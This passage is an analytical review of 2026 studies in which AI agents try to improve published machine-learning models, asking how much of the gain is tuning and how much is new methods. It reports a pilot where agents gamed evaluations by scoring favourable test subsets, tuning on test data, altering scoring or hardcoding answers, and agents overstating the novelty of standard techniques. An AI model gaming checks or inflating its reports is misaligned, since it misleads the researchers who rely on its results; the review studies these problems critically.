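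Jin and colleagues didn't isolate the effect of tuning. They sorted most of the tips by topic, including model and training, but their ablations remove kinds of advice, and each kind covers several topics. Giving the agent only the training tips would come closer to measuring how much tuning advice helps.

### Gains that have no switch

A scaffold has settings for memory, search policy and a final ensemble, but usually none for tuning or new algorithms, because these are part of the code the agent writes. Testing the effect of a new algorithm in AIDE would require finding one in its programs and retraining the program without it, which none of the ablations above does.

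MLE-STAR automates part of this analysis by disabling blocks of a finished program and measuring the resulting loss. However, these ablations are meant to guide the agent, and their results depend on small validation sets and on scripts that can go wrong, as in the Spaceship Titanic example. Nam and colleagues report that a language model judged MLE-STAR's solutions sufficiently novel compared with Kaggle discussions of the same contests. They offer this as reassurance about memorised answers, but a program can differ from every discussion post and still consist entirely of published techniques.

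Some measured gains don't come from tuning, known methods, ensembling or new algorithms. In a competition on predicting the properties of materials, Gemini 2.0 Flash loaded the main table and ignored the files describing each crystal's geometry. MLE-STAR includes a check for unused data, and with it the error fell from 0.0591 to 0.0559. Gains from submitting a valid file more often, avoiding failed downloads, or noticing that data arrive two days late also fall outside those four sources. A breakdown into the four would have to account for these gains, which on MLE-bench can be as large as the effects that researchers set out to measure.

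## An experiment that allowed an agent only hyperparameter search

None of the ablations on MLE-bench agents isolated the effect of hyperparameter tuning. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) did so in *Automating ML for Science*. They had an agent improve published scientific models under ordinary conditions, then repeat six of the benchmarks with only hyperparameter search allowed. Tuning alone produced a little under half of the usual gain on two benchmarks and about a tenth on three. On the sixth, the agent gained very little even under ordinary conditions.

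### Twenty benchmarks and their published best models

The study's testbed, AGENT4SCI, has 25 tasks drawn from 20 published benchmarks in 11 scientific fields. The tasks include finding dead trees in aerial photographs, cleaning up signals from a dark-matter detector and designing RNA sequences that fold into a given shape. An agent gets the benchmark's paper, its code, the training data and a working copy of the best published model. It has 12 hours and eight H200 graphics processors to improve the score on the benchmark's own metric, without human help.

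The baselines are therefore much stronger than most of MLGym's. Zhong and colleagues reran every published model before using it, and an agent has to beat the rerun's score. Six of the 20 reruns differ from the originally published scores by more than noise. On DART-Eval, a genomics benchmark, the original researchers had used LoRA, which trains a small add-on to a large network. Zhong and colleagues trained the whole network instead, and the score rose from 0.515 to 0.544. This 5.6% improvement, made before any agent had started, is about as much as the main agent later added. On CarbonGlobe, a benchmark for forecasting the carbon in forests, the error rose from 0.571 to 0.604. The original researchers had used the test set to choose among versions of their model, while the rerun used a tenth of the training data for this.

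The "published best" results also faced very different amounts of competition. Thirteen of the benchmarks appeared in 2025, and the best published result on a benchmark that new may be the best of a few models its creators tried. ProteinGym, which covers the effects of mutations in proteins, has a public leaderboard whose top entry is the baseline. The best agent beat it by 1.1%, the smallest winning margin in the suite.

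The selection rules also favour agents. Zhong and colleagues kept a benchmark only if its best model left room for improvement, trained within six hours on one processor, and had validation data similar to the test data. The last rule probably helps tuning in particular, because settings that do well on the validation data then usually do well on the test data.

The researchers first ran a pilot on 12 tasks, in which agents worked in the original code repositories with all the released data. On 5 of the 12, the agents gamed the evaluation. They reported scores on only a favourable part of the test set, used test data to choose hyperparameters, altered the scoring procedure or wrote answers directly into the program. These gains can't be sensibly divided between tuning and methods, and settings chosen on test data would have looked like very successful tuning.

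In the main experiments, the agent's environment doesn't contain the test data. A second agent scores the submission, and a third, which checks the logs for misconduct, flagged none of the runs. Auditors built on models from three companies rechecked 40 of the 80 runs and also found no misconduct, although all three caught the cheating in each of the five pilot cases.

### Gains without restrictions

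Zhong and colleagues, who work at Anthropic or belong to its fellows programme, tested two Anthropic models and two from competitors, each in its maker's own coding software. A gain is the change in score divided by the baseline score, with the sign reversed for metrics where lower is better, so an error that falls from 0.50 to 0.40 is a 20% gain.

| Agent | Mean gain, 20 benchmarks | Mean gain without Mars-Bench and PFDelta | Benchmarks where it fell below the baseline |
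|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.4% | 5.4% | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9.6% | 6.0% | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.8% | 4.4% | 5 |
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 4.4% | 4.2% | 4 |

Opus's gains of 46.4% on Mars-Bench and 64.4% on PFDelta make up more than half of its total. Without them, its lead over Codex shrinks from 6 points to a little over 1 (third column, recalculated from the individual results).

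On every benchmark, at least one of the four agents beat the baseline. This result is weaker than it sounds, because it picks the best agent by test-set score and several margins are small. On ATAT, which involves classifying astronomical objects that change in brightness, the best gain was 1.5%, and one repeat of the Opus run ended 0.3% below the baseline.

### Shares of tasks, not of the gain

Zhong and colleagues also sorted the trajectories of three agents into seven categories of technique. Hyperparameter tuning appeared in 56% of Opus's trajectories, 48% of Gemini's and 44% of Codex's. Architecture changes appeared in 44% of Opus's and 32% of Gemini's. Feature engineering, data augmentation (training on altered copies of the examples) and loss design each appeared in 24% of Codex's.

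The figures are almost certainly shares of tasks, which would mean tuning featured in 14 of Opus's 25 tasks and architecture changes in 11. All the figures are multiples of 4%, and each of the chart's 25 tasks is 4% of the total. The two Opus figures add up to exactly 100%, but the four Codex categories alone add up to 116%, so the figures can't be shares of each agent's gain.

The paper doesn't define "featured" or identify who decided which techniques qualified. An agent that works for 12 hours surely adjusts a learning rate on more than 14 of 25 tasks, so the count may cover only the main techniques of each run. As in the MLE-bench counts, a technique gets the same credit whether it added 0.1% or 60%.

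Agents' own labels for their ideas are no better as a guide. In run after run, Claude treated a cosine learning-rate schedule as a creative breakthrough. This schedule, which lowers the learning rate along a smooth curve during training, has been standard practice for years. A researcher who relied on the logged reasoning to find new algorithms would have counted the schedule many times.

### The tuning-only run

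For the restricted runs, Zhong and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the same eight processors and 12 hours. The agent could run random search, which tries settings drawn at random, or TPE, which uses the results so far to decide which settings to try next. Both came from Optuna, a standard tuning library, and the search program picked the values. The agent could vary only the settings exposed in the baseline's configuration, and could not change the loss, the backbone, the architecture or any other structural part.

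The comparison uses four unrestricted runs per benchmark, the original one and three repeats.

| Benchmark | Baseline in its source paper | Four unrestricted runs | Mean | Tuning only | Tuning as share of mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DART-Eval | fixed settings | 5.8 to 6.4 | 6.1 | 2.7 | 44% |
| TIDMAD | fixed settings | 7.1 to 7.8 | 7.5 | 3.5 | 47% |
| CheMixHub | tuned by search | 10.7 to 12.4 | 11.6 | 1.4 | 12% |
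| Mars-Bench | tuned by search | 44.3 to 47.6 | 45.9 | 4.3 | 9% |
| PFDelta | tuned by search | 29.4 to 65.3 | 47.9 | 4.6 | 10% |
| ATAT | tuned on validation data | −0.3 to 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | too small to read |

Across the six benchmarks, tuning improved on the baseline by 2.8% on average, while the unrestricted agent improved on it by 19.9%, so tuning achieved 14% of the unrestricted agent's gain. That figure mostly reflects Mars-Bench and PFDelta, which have by far the largest gains. If the five readable benchmarks count equally, the average share is 24%.

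Tuning recovered nearly half of the unrestricted agent's gain on the two benchmarks with untuned baselines, and about a tenth on the three where the original researchers had already searched for good settings. The shares differ mainly because the unrestricted agent gained much more from other changes on Mars-Bench and PFDelta. As the middle columns show, tuning itself was worth roughly the same in both groups, with gains of 2.7% and 3.5% on the untuned baselines and 1.4%, 4.3% and 4.6% on the tuned ones. These figures don't really support the idea that the earlier search had used up most of what tuning could give.

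The experiment also defines tuning narrowly. It counts the number and width of layers as architecture, though researchers often include them in a hyperparameter search, and it excludes learning-rate schedules that the original code didn't offer as an option. A wider definition would give tuning a larger share, possibly a much larger one, because Zhong and colleagues list deeper or wider models and cosine schedules among Opus's most common changes.

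The agent also had little time to search on some benchmarks. One training run on PFDelta takes about an hour and a half, so 96 processor-hours allow around 64 full runs, which is few for a model with several interacting settings. On CheMixHub, two of the three tasks train in three minutes or less, so the agent could have tried thousands of configurations. Tuning gained only 1.4% there, which is fairly good evidence that better settings for the original model were not available.

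The paper gives one tuning-only result per benchmark and doesn't say how many runs it comes from. This probably matters little for DART-Eval, TIDMAD, CheMixHub and Mars-Bench, because the unrestricted runs scored similarly and even the lowest was far above the tuning-only result. On ATAT, the difference between the tuning-only and unrestricted results is smaller than the variation between runs.

The experiment added only tuning to the baseline, but tuning might improve results more once an agent has changed the loss or the network. Measuring this would have required a second run that allowed everything except tuning.

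### A known detector on Mars-Bench

Mars-Bench is a collection of image datasets from Mars, and AGENT4SCI uses two of its tasks, labelling terrain and finding small volcanic cones. On cone detection, Opus raised the score (mAP, on a scale of 0 to 100) from 16.5 to 30.4, a gain of 84%. The 46.4% gain for Mars-Bench is the average of the two tasks, so terrain labelling must have improved by only about 9%.

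According to Zhong and colleagues, the main change there was to replace the baseline's detector, RetinaNet (published in 2017), with an older design, Faster R-CNN (published in 2015). The agent had the *Mars-Bench* paper, in which Purohit, Gajera and colleagues (2025) list Faster R-CNN among the four detectors they tested.

That makes the size of the gain harder to explain. Purohit and colleagues ran a grid search, which tries every combination from a list of settings, for each model they tested. If RetinaNet was the best of their four detectors on cones, their own Faster R-CNN scored at most about 16, so the agent's version must have differed in more than the choice of detector. Zhong and colleagues attribute the gain to the detector in one place and to a stronger backbone in another, so the agent probably changed both. Both are known methods under the definition used here, and the gain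 appeared in all four runs.

### A loss built from the metric on PFDelta

*PF∆*, or PFDelta (Rivera, Bhagavathula and colleagues, 2025), describes a problem that electricity grid operators have to solve. They need to calculate the voltages and power flows throughout the grid from the demand and the generator settings. At every junction, the power flowing in has to equal the power flowing out. Conventional solvers are accurate but too slow to check thousands of possible outages every few minutes, so researchers train neural networks to predict the answer.

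The benchmark's metric measures how badly a prediction violates the balance. At junction *i* the mismatch is

|Δ*Sᵢ*| = √(Δ*pᵢ*² + Δ*qᵢ*²)

where Δ*pᵢ* and Δ*qᵢ* are the errors in the two components of alternating-current power, active and reactive. A perfect solution scores 0, and the metric that agents had to improve, PBL, is the average mismatch.

In the run that gained 64.4%, Opus added a squared form of this metric to the training loss. The square probably matters because the slope of a square root grows without limit as the mismatch approaches zero, which can make training unstable, while Δ*p*² + Δ*q*² avoids this problem. The agent also raised one loss weight from 0.1 to 0.3 and switched to a cosine schedule with warm-up. These two changes are ordinary tuning or close to it, so the new loss term doesn't account for the whole gain.

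Two of the four runs found this reformulation, and they gained 64.4% and 65.3%. The other two gained 32.5% and 29.4%. All four used the same model, budget and instructions, and none was close to the mean gain of 47.9%. The tuning-only agent gained 4.6%, so even the runs that missed the new loss gained around 26 points more. The paper doesn't explain this difference. It presumably came from changes to the network or the loss, which the restricted agent could not make, but nobody has identified those changes.

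Codex, with no restrictions, also gained 4.6% on PFDelta. It tended to launch one long script of experiments within the first hour and wait for it to finish without checking intermediate results, so its approach resembled an automated search more than Opus's did.

Zhong and colleagues call the loss a "non-obvious reformulation" and credit it to domain insight, but the idea was already in print. Rivera and colleagues, whose paper was also in the agent's folder, describe two earlier models that learn without solved examples, GraphNeuralSolver and TypedGNN. GraphNeuralSolver does this by minimizing the power-balance equations directly. They also describe CANOS, whose loss combines prediction error with a penalty for violating constraints, and the baseline is a version of CANOS. The agent's exact formula may be unpublished, but adding a power-balance term to a loss is a known method, and the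 squared form looks like a standard precaution. An ablation comparing the agent's formula with the published ones could still show that the difference matters. It would take three or four training runs per version.

### The rest of the gain on the other benchmarks

*CheMixHub* (Rajaonson, Rajabi Kochi and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark on the properties of chemical mixtures, and AGENT4SCI uses its tasks on smells, fuels and polymers. Nearly 90% of Opus's gain there came from something other than tuning, which Zhong and colleagues don't identify. Gemini relied more on feature engineering than the other agents and had the largest gain on this benchmark (17.4%), so better descriptions of the molecules are a reasonable guess. Zhong and colleagues also don't identify the source of the other half of the gains on DART-Eval and TIDMAD.

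Some of the remainder may come from ensembling. The restricted agent apparently could not average models, and Zhong and colleagues found that unrestricted agents often turned to tuning and ensembling once an early change had worked. On CarbonGlobe, Opus's final solution averaged 14 copies or variants of the baseline model, took roughly 49 processor-hours to train and gained 14.7%. However, nobody compared one of those models alone with the full ensemble, and CarbonGlobe isn't one of the six benchmarks in the tuning experiment.

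### The fourteen benchmarks left out

Zhong and colleagues chose the six benchmarks to span the range of improvement, including the two largest gains. In the original runs, Opus gained an average of 22.8% on these six and 5.1% on the other 14. Eight of the 14 baselines had fixed settings in their source papers, compared with two of the six. If tuning also gained around 3% on the other 14, as it did on the six, it would account for more than half of their gain. This is a guess from a small sample, but tuning's share of "about a tenth" may hold only for benchmarks where an agent found a large improvement.

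The experiment could therefore be consistent with MLGym's claim that agents usually improve by finding better hyperparameters, if "usually" means on most tasks. The claim would be wrong if it were about the total size of the gains on the six benchmarks.

The restricted runs also used only one model, and no human researchers attempted the same tasks. Zhong and colleagues say they could not get the right experts for long enough. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell whether the changes that filled the gap were difficult to find or whether a specialist would have tried them right away. For Faster R-CNN, it seems quite likely that a specialist would have.

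### Instructions that discourage tuning

Zhong and colleagues also tried to steer agents away from tuning. They wrote three sets of instructions, which they call plug-in skills, and gave them to Opus and Codex for a second round of runs on all 20 benchmarks.

The first set applies at the start. The agent plays a "crazy research scientist" who despises hyperparameter tuning, and it sends out four sub-agents to review the literature on the scientific problem and on machine learning in general. It then sorts its plans into risky and safe ones and moves any that amount to tuning to the safe list. The second set covers running experiments. The agent must start with the risky plans, keep every processor busy, speed up slow code and diagnose failures before dropping an idea, and it may not tune the baseline in the first round. Under the third set, the agent stops once an hour to answer questions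 such as whether a domain expert would find its current experiment interesting.

The table shows the mean and the benchmarks with the largest or oddest changes, as percentage gains over the baseline.

| Benchmark | Opus | Opus with instructions | Codex | Codex with instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MassSpecGym (identifying molecules) | 7.6 | 39.5 | 14.2 | 23.0 |
| GEO-Bench-2 (crops in satellite images) | 9.6 | 37.9 | −2.8 | 12.7 |
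| PFDelta | 64.4 | 91.0 | 4.6 | −12.8 |
| TIDMAD | 7.4 | 30.0 | 7.7 | 13.3 |
| CarbonGlobe | 14.7 | 35.3 | −1.3 | 17.9 |
| Mars-Bench | 46.4 | 61.4 | 7.6 | 42.7 |
| LITHOS (minerals in rock images) | −3.8 | 7.0 | 4.8 | −10.0 |
| Mean of all 20 | 10.4 | 20.1 | 4.4 | 8.1 |

The improvement is convincing for Opus, which scored higher on 18 of the 20 benchmarks. On TIDMAD, its new result is far outside the range of the four earlier runs. Codex improved on 12 of 20, and it would improve on at least that many about a quarter of the time if the instructions had no effect. Nearly half of its total rise came from Mars-Bench, where it may simply have found a better detector or backbone, as Opus had done without the instructions.

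The instructions changed several things at once, so the rise can't be credited to new ideas alone. The literature review instructions told agents to look for the strongest available methods and the latest pretrained models, and an agent that follows this advice will mostly adopt known methods. The second set of instructions addressed wasted computing time. Zhong and colleagues had noticed that processors often sat idle in the ordinary runs, so part of the rise could come from running more experiments, whatever their content. The hourly questions may have helped by getting an agent to abandon an approach that wasn't working or to notice a crashed job.

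The solutions often used more computing power too. The instructed agent spent more processor-hours on training for Mars-Bench and GEO-Bench-2. On those two benchmarks and TreeFinder, the dead-tree benchmark, its solutions took more than ten times as long as the baseline to make predictions, because they used larger backbones, ensembles and averaged predictions over altered copies of each image. On CarbonGlobe, by contrast, the agent replaced a model that forecasts one step at a time with a transformer that produces the whole forecast at once. Predictions became about 500 times faster, and training took under 6 processor-hours instead of 49. This is the study's clearest example of a gain from better design, although the final solution still averages eight transformers.

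Zhong and colleagues didn't test the three sets of instructions separately, so it's unclear how much each contributed to the doubling. A run with only the advice on processors would show how much comes from using the hardware properly, while one that only forbade tuning would address the effect of tuning more directly. They also wrote the instructions after studying failures on these same benchmarks, and they acknowledge that the effect may be smaller elsewhere.

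The rise on PFDelta from 64.4% to 91.0% needs particular caution. The instructed agent made the power-balance error its main training loss. At prediction time, it used the network's output as the starting point for solving the power-flow equations and adjusted the voltages until the mismatch nearly disappeared. Zhong and colleagues present this as physics-informed reasoning, but they also point out that a conventional solver finds the exact answer on these small grids and that the benchmark's script doesn't measure time. An agent could get a near-perfect score by calling the solver and ignoring the network. The instructed agent didn't go that far, but the metric didn't penalize its extra work at prediction time, even though the network's purpose is to be fast.

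### Three days instead of twelve hours

Zhong and colleagues dealt with this problem in a longer experiment. They moved to a grid with 2,000 junctions, where the conventional solver is too slow, and penalized predictions that took longer than a reference network's. Opus and Codex each had three days and the added instructions.

Opus reduced the error by 88%, mainly by switching to a different published type of network and making it wider. It did most of the useful work in the first 12 hours and spent the remaining 60 adjusting learning rates, despite the instructions. Codex reduced the error by 99.5%. It used a network's prediction as the starting point for a solver on the GPU and gave harder cases more solver steps, up to four, where the standard method runs 50. Codex's method takes about 54 milliseconds per case in batches, compared with 3.3 for Opus's network, so some of its accuracy comes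 from longer computation. Starting a solver from a learned guess is a familiar idea, but the rule for distributing the steps may be original, though nobody tested the method without it to see how much it contributed.

The same two agents also had three days on CarbonGlobe, and neither rediscovered the transformer design that had worked in 12 hours. Opus improved the test score by 8.8%, less than in its ordinary 12-hour run. Codex trained 80 to 100 different models and blended their predictions in hundreds of small steps, each time keeping whatever lowered the validation error. That error fell by 37%, from 0.604 to 0.379, but the test error was 0.753, 25% worse than the baseline.

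Zhong and colleagues attribute the gap between the validation and test scores to the ensemble overfitting the validation data. Their table labels the validation score as the ensemble's and the test score as a single model's, so the two scores may not come from the same solution. If they do, this is the selection problem from the MLE-bench searches on a larger scale, with 1,449 candidate predictions to choose from. Counting gains from the validation log would have credited ensembling with the largest CarbonGlobe improvement in the study.

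## Cases where agents are said to have found something beyond tuning

Several 2026 studies credit agents with more than good settings. One describes training recipes as non-trivial, another has an agent redesign a vision model over ten weeks, and in a third an agent beats a method from a leading conference. In each case a score rose after an agent changed something. Four questions help to judge what the change itself was worth:

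- Was the baseline well tuned? An agent can gain a great deal by repairing poor settings or adding a standard part that the starting program lacks.
- Did an ablation isolate the change from the other edits in the same trial?
- Had anyone published the idea before? The loss an agent wrote for PFDelta, for example, looked like an original insight but had close published relatives.
- Does the gain hold on other data or at a larger scale? If nobody has checked, the change may suit only one dataset, or luck may have selected it.

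A method's novelty has to be judged separately from its usefulness, because a published method can be an excellent choice and an original one can be useless outside the dataset it came from.

### A 39% gain, mostly from more training

In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026), Ning, Li and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon had agents improve three public training recipes. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.7 and had a speciality, such as architecture, data or the optimizer. It read a log of earlier trials, edited the training program and submitted it to a scoring program that it couldn't change. The researchers did not intervene once a run had started.

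| Task | Score | Start | Best | Change | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter Golf | error in predicting text (lower is better) | 1.0810 | 1.0722 | −0.81% | 900 |
| NanoChat-D12 | CORE, a score on language tasks (higher is better) | 0.1618 | 0.2244 | +38.7% | 200 |
| CIFAR-10 Airbench96 | seconds of training to reach 96% accuracy | 26.36 | 25.15 | −4.59% | 97 |

In NanoChat-D12, the agents train a 12-layer language model for at most 90 minutes on eight graphics processors. Most layers in the starting recipe let each word attend to only a short stretch of earlier text. An agent noticed that these layers ran on slow code on the researchers' hardware. It replaced them with full-length attention layers, which could use FlashAttention, a fast implementation published in 2022. Later trials trained the model on more text. The log gives the score after each stage:

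| Change | CORE afterwards | Rise | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-length attention in every layer | 0.1695 | 0.0077 | 12% |
| More training text | 0.2029 | 0.0334 | 53% |
| Still more text, with schedule changes | 0.2241 | 0.0212 | 34% |
| A learned bias on the output | 0.2244 | 0.0003 | under 1% |

About 87% of the gain therefore came with longer training, which counts as tuning. Ning and colleagues argue that the faster attention code freed the time for this, but it probably freed only part of that time. The setting for the amount of text rose from 12 to 130, so the new code would have had to make training almost eleven times faster to free all of it. More likely, the starting recipe finished long before the 90 minutes were up. In an appendix, however, the researchers describe 12, 100 and 130 as the amounts for three stages of training, which would weaken this argument. A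 run with the original attention code and enough text to fill the 90 minutes would settle the question, but they don't report one.

The agent's diagnosis of the slow code was good engineering. But full-length attention is the older and simpler architecture, so the change undid a refinement. We can learn very little from the last step, because 0.0003 is a tiny difference between single training runs.

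### Smaller gains on recipes that people had already tuned

The agents started from a much stronger baseline in Parameter Golf, a public contest to train the best language model that fits into 16 megabytes, using ten minutes on eight processors. Human entrants had already reduced the error from 1.2244, the score of a simple reference model, to 1.0810. The agents reduced it by a further 0.0088, about 6% of the human improvement.

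The winning program contains several changes to the model's structure, including a learned gate on each attention head and a new scaling rule for layers that the model runs repeatedly. The change that looks most original affects how the model learns during evaluation. The contest lets a model keep learning from text after its predictions on that text have been scored, and an agent added z-loss, a published penalty on large output values, to these updates only. The first version exceeded the size limit by 2,056 bytes, and a later trial kept the idea and saved the space elsewhere. Nobody seems to have checked whether this exact combination was new. The agents could search the web and read a library of other contest submissions, so some of their ideas may have come from competitors.

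The log shows only how much each change added on top of the earlier ones. The last two accepted changes lowered the error by 0.000005 and 0.000036. The researchers' software warns an agent that it has stopped making progress when its recent changes all stay below 0.0005, so these two gains could easily be noise. The total gain is much larger than that threshold and less likely to be noise.

The ablations in this study remove parts of the search but leave the recipe unchanged, so they don't show which changes to the training program mattered. After 200 trials, the specialists had reached 1.0731, ten agents with identical instructions 1.0745, a single agent 1.0754, and specialists without the log of earlier trials 1.0774. Feedback evidently helps an agent avoid repeating failures, although each figure comes from only one run.

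On CIFAR-10 Airbench96, the agents shortened training from 45 passes through the data to 42, raised the learning rate, halved the warm-up period and skipped accuracy checks used only for logging. The first three changes are tuning, and the fourth only removes unnecessary work. The final recipe averaged 96.008% accuracy over ten runs, 0.008 percentage points above the required 96%. Repeated runs of one CIFAR-10 recipe typically differ by about a tenth of a point, so an average of ten is uncertain by about 0.03 points, roughly four times the margin. Since 81 of the 97 trials missed the accuracy requirement, the winner may have met it partly by luck.

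The researchers support the word "non-trivial" by counting the trials that proposed architecture changes. They found 157 of 1,197 (13.1%) and treat this as a lower bound on edits that go beyond changing numbers. But they counted trials by speciality, and every speciality got about the same number. Architecture was one of ten specialities in Parameter Golf, where it supplied 10.6% of the trials, and one of five in the other two tasks, where it supplied about 21%. The 13.1% therefore mostly reflects how the researchers divided the work. The count also includes trials that crashed or whose ideas were rejected.

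Ning and colleagues claim that the agents combine and transfer known techniques rather than invent something like the original transformer, which is a far higher bar than the definition of a new algorithm used here. They scored each recipe only on its own task, so it's unclear whether any of the structural changes would help a different model.

### A transformer that lacked a standard layer

Safdar and Saadeldin (2026), in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, chose a less familiar problem. A vision transformer normally lets patches of an image exchange information through attention. Their agent had to build one in which only the channels, the features the network computes, exchange information this way. Published recipes mostly suit the usual design, so the agent couldn't just copy one. It tested about a hundred changes, one at a time, over ten weeks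 and 2,400 GPU hours, keeping those that raised accuracy and reverting the rest.

On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 69.67% to 96.59%. The first accepted change, which added a feedforward layer to every attention block, produced 21.41 of the 26.92 percentage points. The starting model had lacked this small network, which has followed attention in the standard transformer since 2017. The researchers logged the addition as a configuration change, so the code apparently already had the option. The starting model was also much smaller than the final one, at 1.72 million parameters versus 5.81 million.

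A later test also suggests that the feedforward layer itself contributed much less than 21 points. When the agent removed the feedforward layers from a much better model, accuracy fell by only 1.07 points, though the test's title, "Deep pure CA", suggests that the agent added attention layers to compensate. The feedforward layer accounts for 80% of the gain if it is credited with the improvement when it was added, but only about 4% if it is credited with the loss when it was removed. Safdar and Saadeldin use the first method in their breakdown.

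The agent worked much like a careful engineer. Raising the learning rate to 0.001 gained 0.77 points, and raising it again gained another 0.19. Raising it to 0.004 lost 0.55, so the agent reversed that change. It tuned the size of a position-encoding filter the same way, where 5×5 beat 3×3 but 7×7 did worse. After a success, it usually tested which part had helped. For example, after adding feedforward layers throughout the network, it tried them in only the last stage and lost 1.11 points.

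The agent ran these ablation tests without being told to, but the researchers didn't repeat them with other random seeds. The agent also accepted gains as small as 0.01 percentage points, which is one photograph if the held-out set had the usual 10,000.

After 42 hypotheses, progress had almost stopped, and the researchers gave the agent access to papers and code repositories. From then on, 76% of its proposals changed code, compared with 5% before, and it cited more than 24 papers. It added extra classifiers partway through the network, a convolution that encodes position, a different activation function and a learned attention temperature, which together raised accuracy by about 1.2 points. The average gain per accepted change was 0.19 points, compared with 0.29 before, even with the feedforward layer left out of the earlier average. When the researchers gave the agent this access, they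 also began to allow code changes and ask for new mechanisms, so the effect of reading the literature cannot be separated from the effects of those changes.

They report that the agent overturned a standard design choice by finding that one attention head works better than several. But in their list of rediscoveries, they say that XCiT, a 2021 model, made the same choice for the same reason. They conclude that the agent selected and adapted published ideas rather than inventing them.

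Its best ImageNet result raises similar doubts. A low-rank version of channel attention, adapted from a 2020 method, Linformer, raised accuracy from 77.65% to 77.91%. The new model had 26.57 million parameters, 20% more than the old one, and no run tested a plain model of that size. The researchers had also listed low-rank attention among five directions in the agent's instructions. Five further variations on the block failed, and the researchers ended the run without giving the improved model the longer training its predecessor had received.

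### Recipe choices that changed sign

Some of the agent's findings on CIFAR-10 reversed when it moved to a larger model and to CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. The table shows how each change affected accuracy, in percentage points.

| Setting | CIFAR-10, 5.8M parameters | CIFAR-100, 22M parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Mixup, which blends training images | switching it off: +0.68 | switching it on: +0.77 |
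| Label smoothing, which makes the target labels less certain | switching it off: +0.13 | switching it on: +0.30 |
| Drop-path, which skips layers at random during training | switching it off: +0.46 | switching it off: −0.60 |

All three techniques make it harder for a network to memorise its training examples. They hurt the small model and helped the large one, so a single cause could explain all three reversals. Memorising is easier with CIFAR-100's 500 training images per class than with CIFAR-10's 5,000, and a model with nearly four times as many parameters can also memorise more easily. The experiment can't separate the effects of dataset and model size, which would require training the large model on CIFAR-10. Safdar and Saadeldin add that differences in training procedure may also have played a part.

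The agent reused its old settings on the larger model and reconsidered them only after a person told it to retune. A gain that an agent reports on one small model may therefore hold only for that model, and this is at least as true of tuned settings as of new designs.

### Rules that block easy gains

*MLS-Bench* builds most of the four questions into its rules instead of checking claims afterwards. In each of its 140 tasks, which span 12 areas, the agent has to produce a better version of one component, such as an optimizer or a training objective.

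Every task comes with at least three strong human methods, which must reach their published performance in the same code before the task is accepted. An agent may edit only the part under study, which the benchmark's developers make just large enough to hold every established method. They lock shared settings such as the number of training passes and the batch size. A program rejects any submitted model whose parameter count exceeds a limit. When the developers removed that limit, average scores did not consistently rise, but some oversized models beat the best human method.

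The score for a metric with a natural ceiling is

score = ((*x* − *w*) / (*c* − *w*))^γ

where *x* is the agent's result, *w* the worst human baseline, *c* the ceiling, and γ the power that puts the best human baseline at exactly 0.5. Suppose that the worst baseline has 60% accuracy and the best has 90%. An agent at 85% then scores 0.32, and one at 92% scores 0.58. The benchmark reports these numbers times 100.

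Each task tests a method in at least three settings, such as different datasets or model sizes, and combines the results by geometric mean. An agent that scores 60, 60 and 5 gets 26, whereas an ordinary average would give 42. Tasks with noisy results use several random seeds. When the developers shrank a task to save computing time, they required the human methods to keep their published ranking, so that a gain at the smaller size would still be some evidence of a gain at the larger one.

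Agents had 20 actions and three test runs per task, without web access. The table compares the agents with the best human method on the same scale. That method averages less than 50 because different human methods are best on different metrics.

| | First test | Final submission | Areas (of 12) where the agent beat the best human method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best human method | | 42.6 | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.1 | 36.0 | 2 |
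| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.5 | 34.9 | 3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 19.5 | 27.8 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 18.1 | 26.3 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 16.5 | 23.2 | 0 |

Agents had six wins that the average doesn't show, three of them in optimization and theory, where Opus scored 50.1 and the best human method 41.3. These wins are probably the best evidence in the benchmark that agents can improve on strong methods, but tuning could still explain them. The rules let agents change settings that define a method, which for an optimizer task include the learning-rate schedule. Experts who read the submissions also said that Opus, the model with the highest average, favoured careful tuning over architectural rewrites.

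The same experts found that agents mostly recombined parts of the human methods they had been shown and presented the result as new. Truly new components were rare, and the agents seldom explained why they should help. GPT-5.4 proposed the most unusual structures but tended to overstate their novelty. A statistical check supports the finding about recombination, since agents scored higher when their code resembled the better human baselines. This link was clearest for the three weakest models.

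More freedom didn't help much either. In one experiment on five language-model tasks, agents could divide a fixed amount of computing among models of 51 million to 345 million parameters, with up to 20 tests instead of three. Only GPT-5.4 improved. The agents were apparently bad at running small tests and predicting which results would hold at full size, which is a large part of a machine learning researcher's job. In another experiment, evolutionary search and further training of the model itself kept or raised scores on the settings the agent could see, while scores on a hidden setting fell.

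### One win in fifteen runs

In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) gave agents the code of five papers honoured at 2025 conferences. They removed each paper's own method but kept the datasets, scoring scripts and earlier methods. An agent had to beat the earlier methods, and the removed method served as a rough upper limit. The researchers blocked web pages about the papers and chose papers that probably came out after the language models' training data ended.

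The agent, running on GPT-5, had three attempts at each problem, with 12 hours and $10 per attempt. It beat the strongest earlier method in one of 15 attempts, and that attempt also beat the withheld method. The problem was to identify which readings in a time series, such as data from a sensor, led a network to its classification. The metric, CPD, measures how far the network's prediction moves when those readings are removed. The letters A and Z appear to stand for replacing them with an average or with zero.

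| | CPD (A) | CPD (Z) |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest earlier method | 0.448 | 0.573 |
| Withheld human method | 0.463 | 0.602 |
| Agent's best attempt | 0.589 | 0.525 |
| Agent's average over three attempts | 0.329 | 0.337 |

The agent won by a wide margin on the first version of the metric and lost to both human methods on the second. The reported 11.5% improvement over the earlier methods matches the average of a 31.5% gain and an 8.4% loss. The explanation method's advantage did not hold even when only the metric's replacement rule changed.

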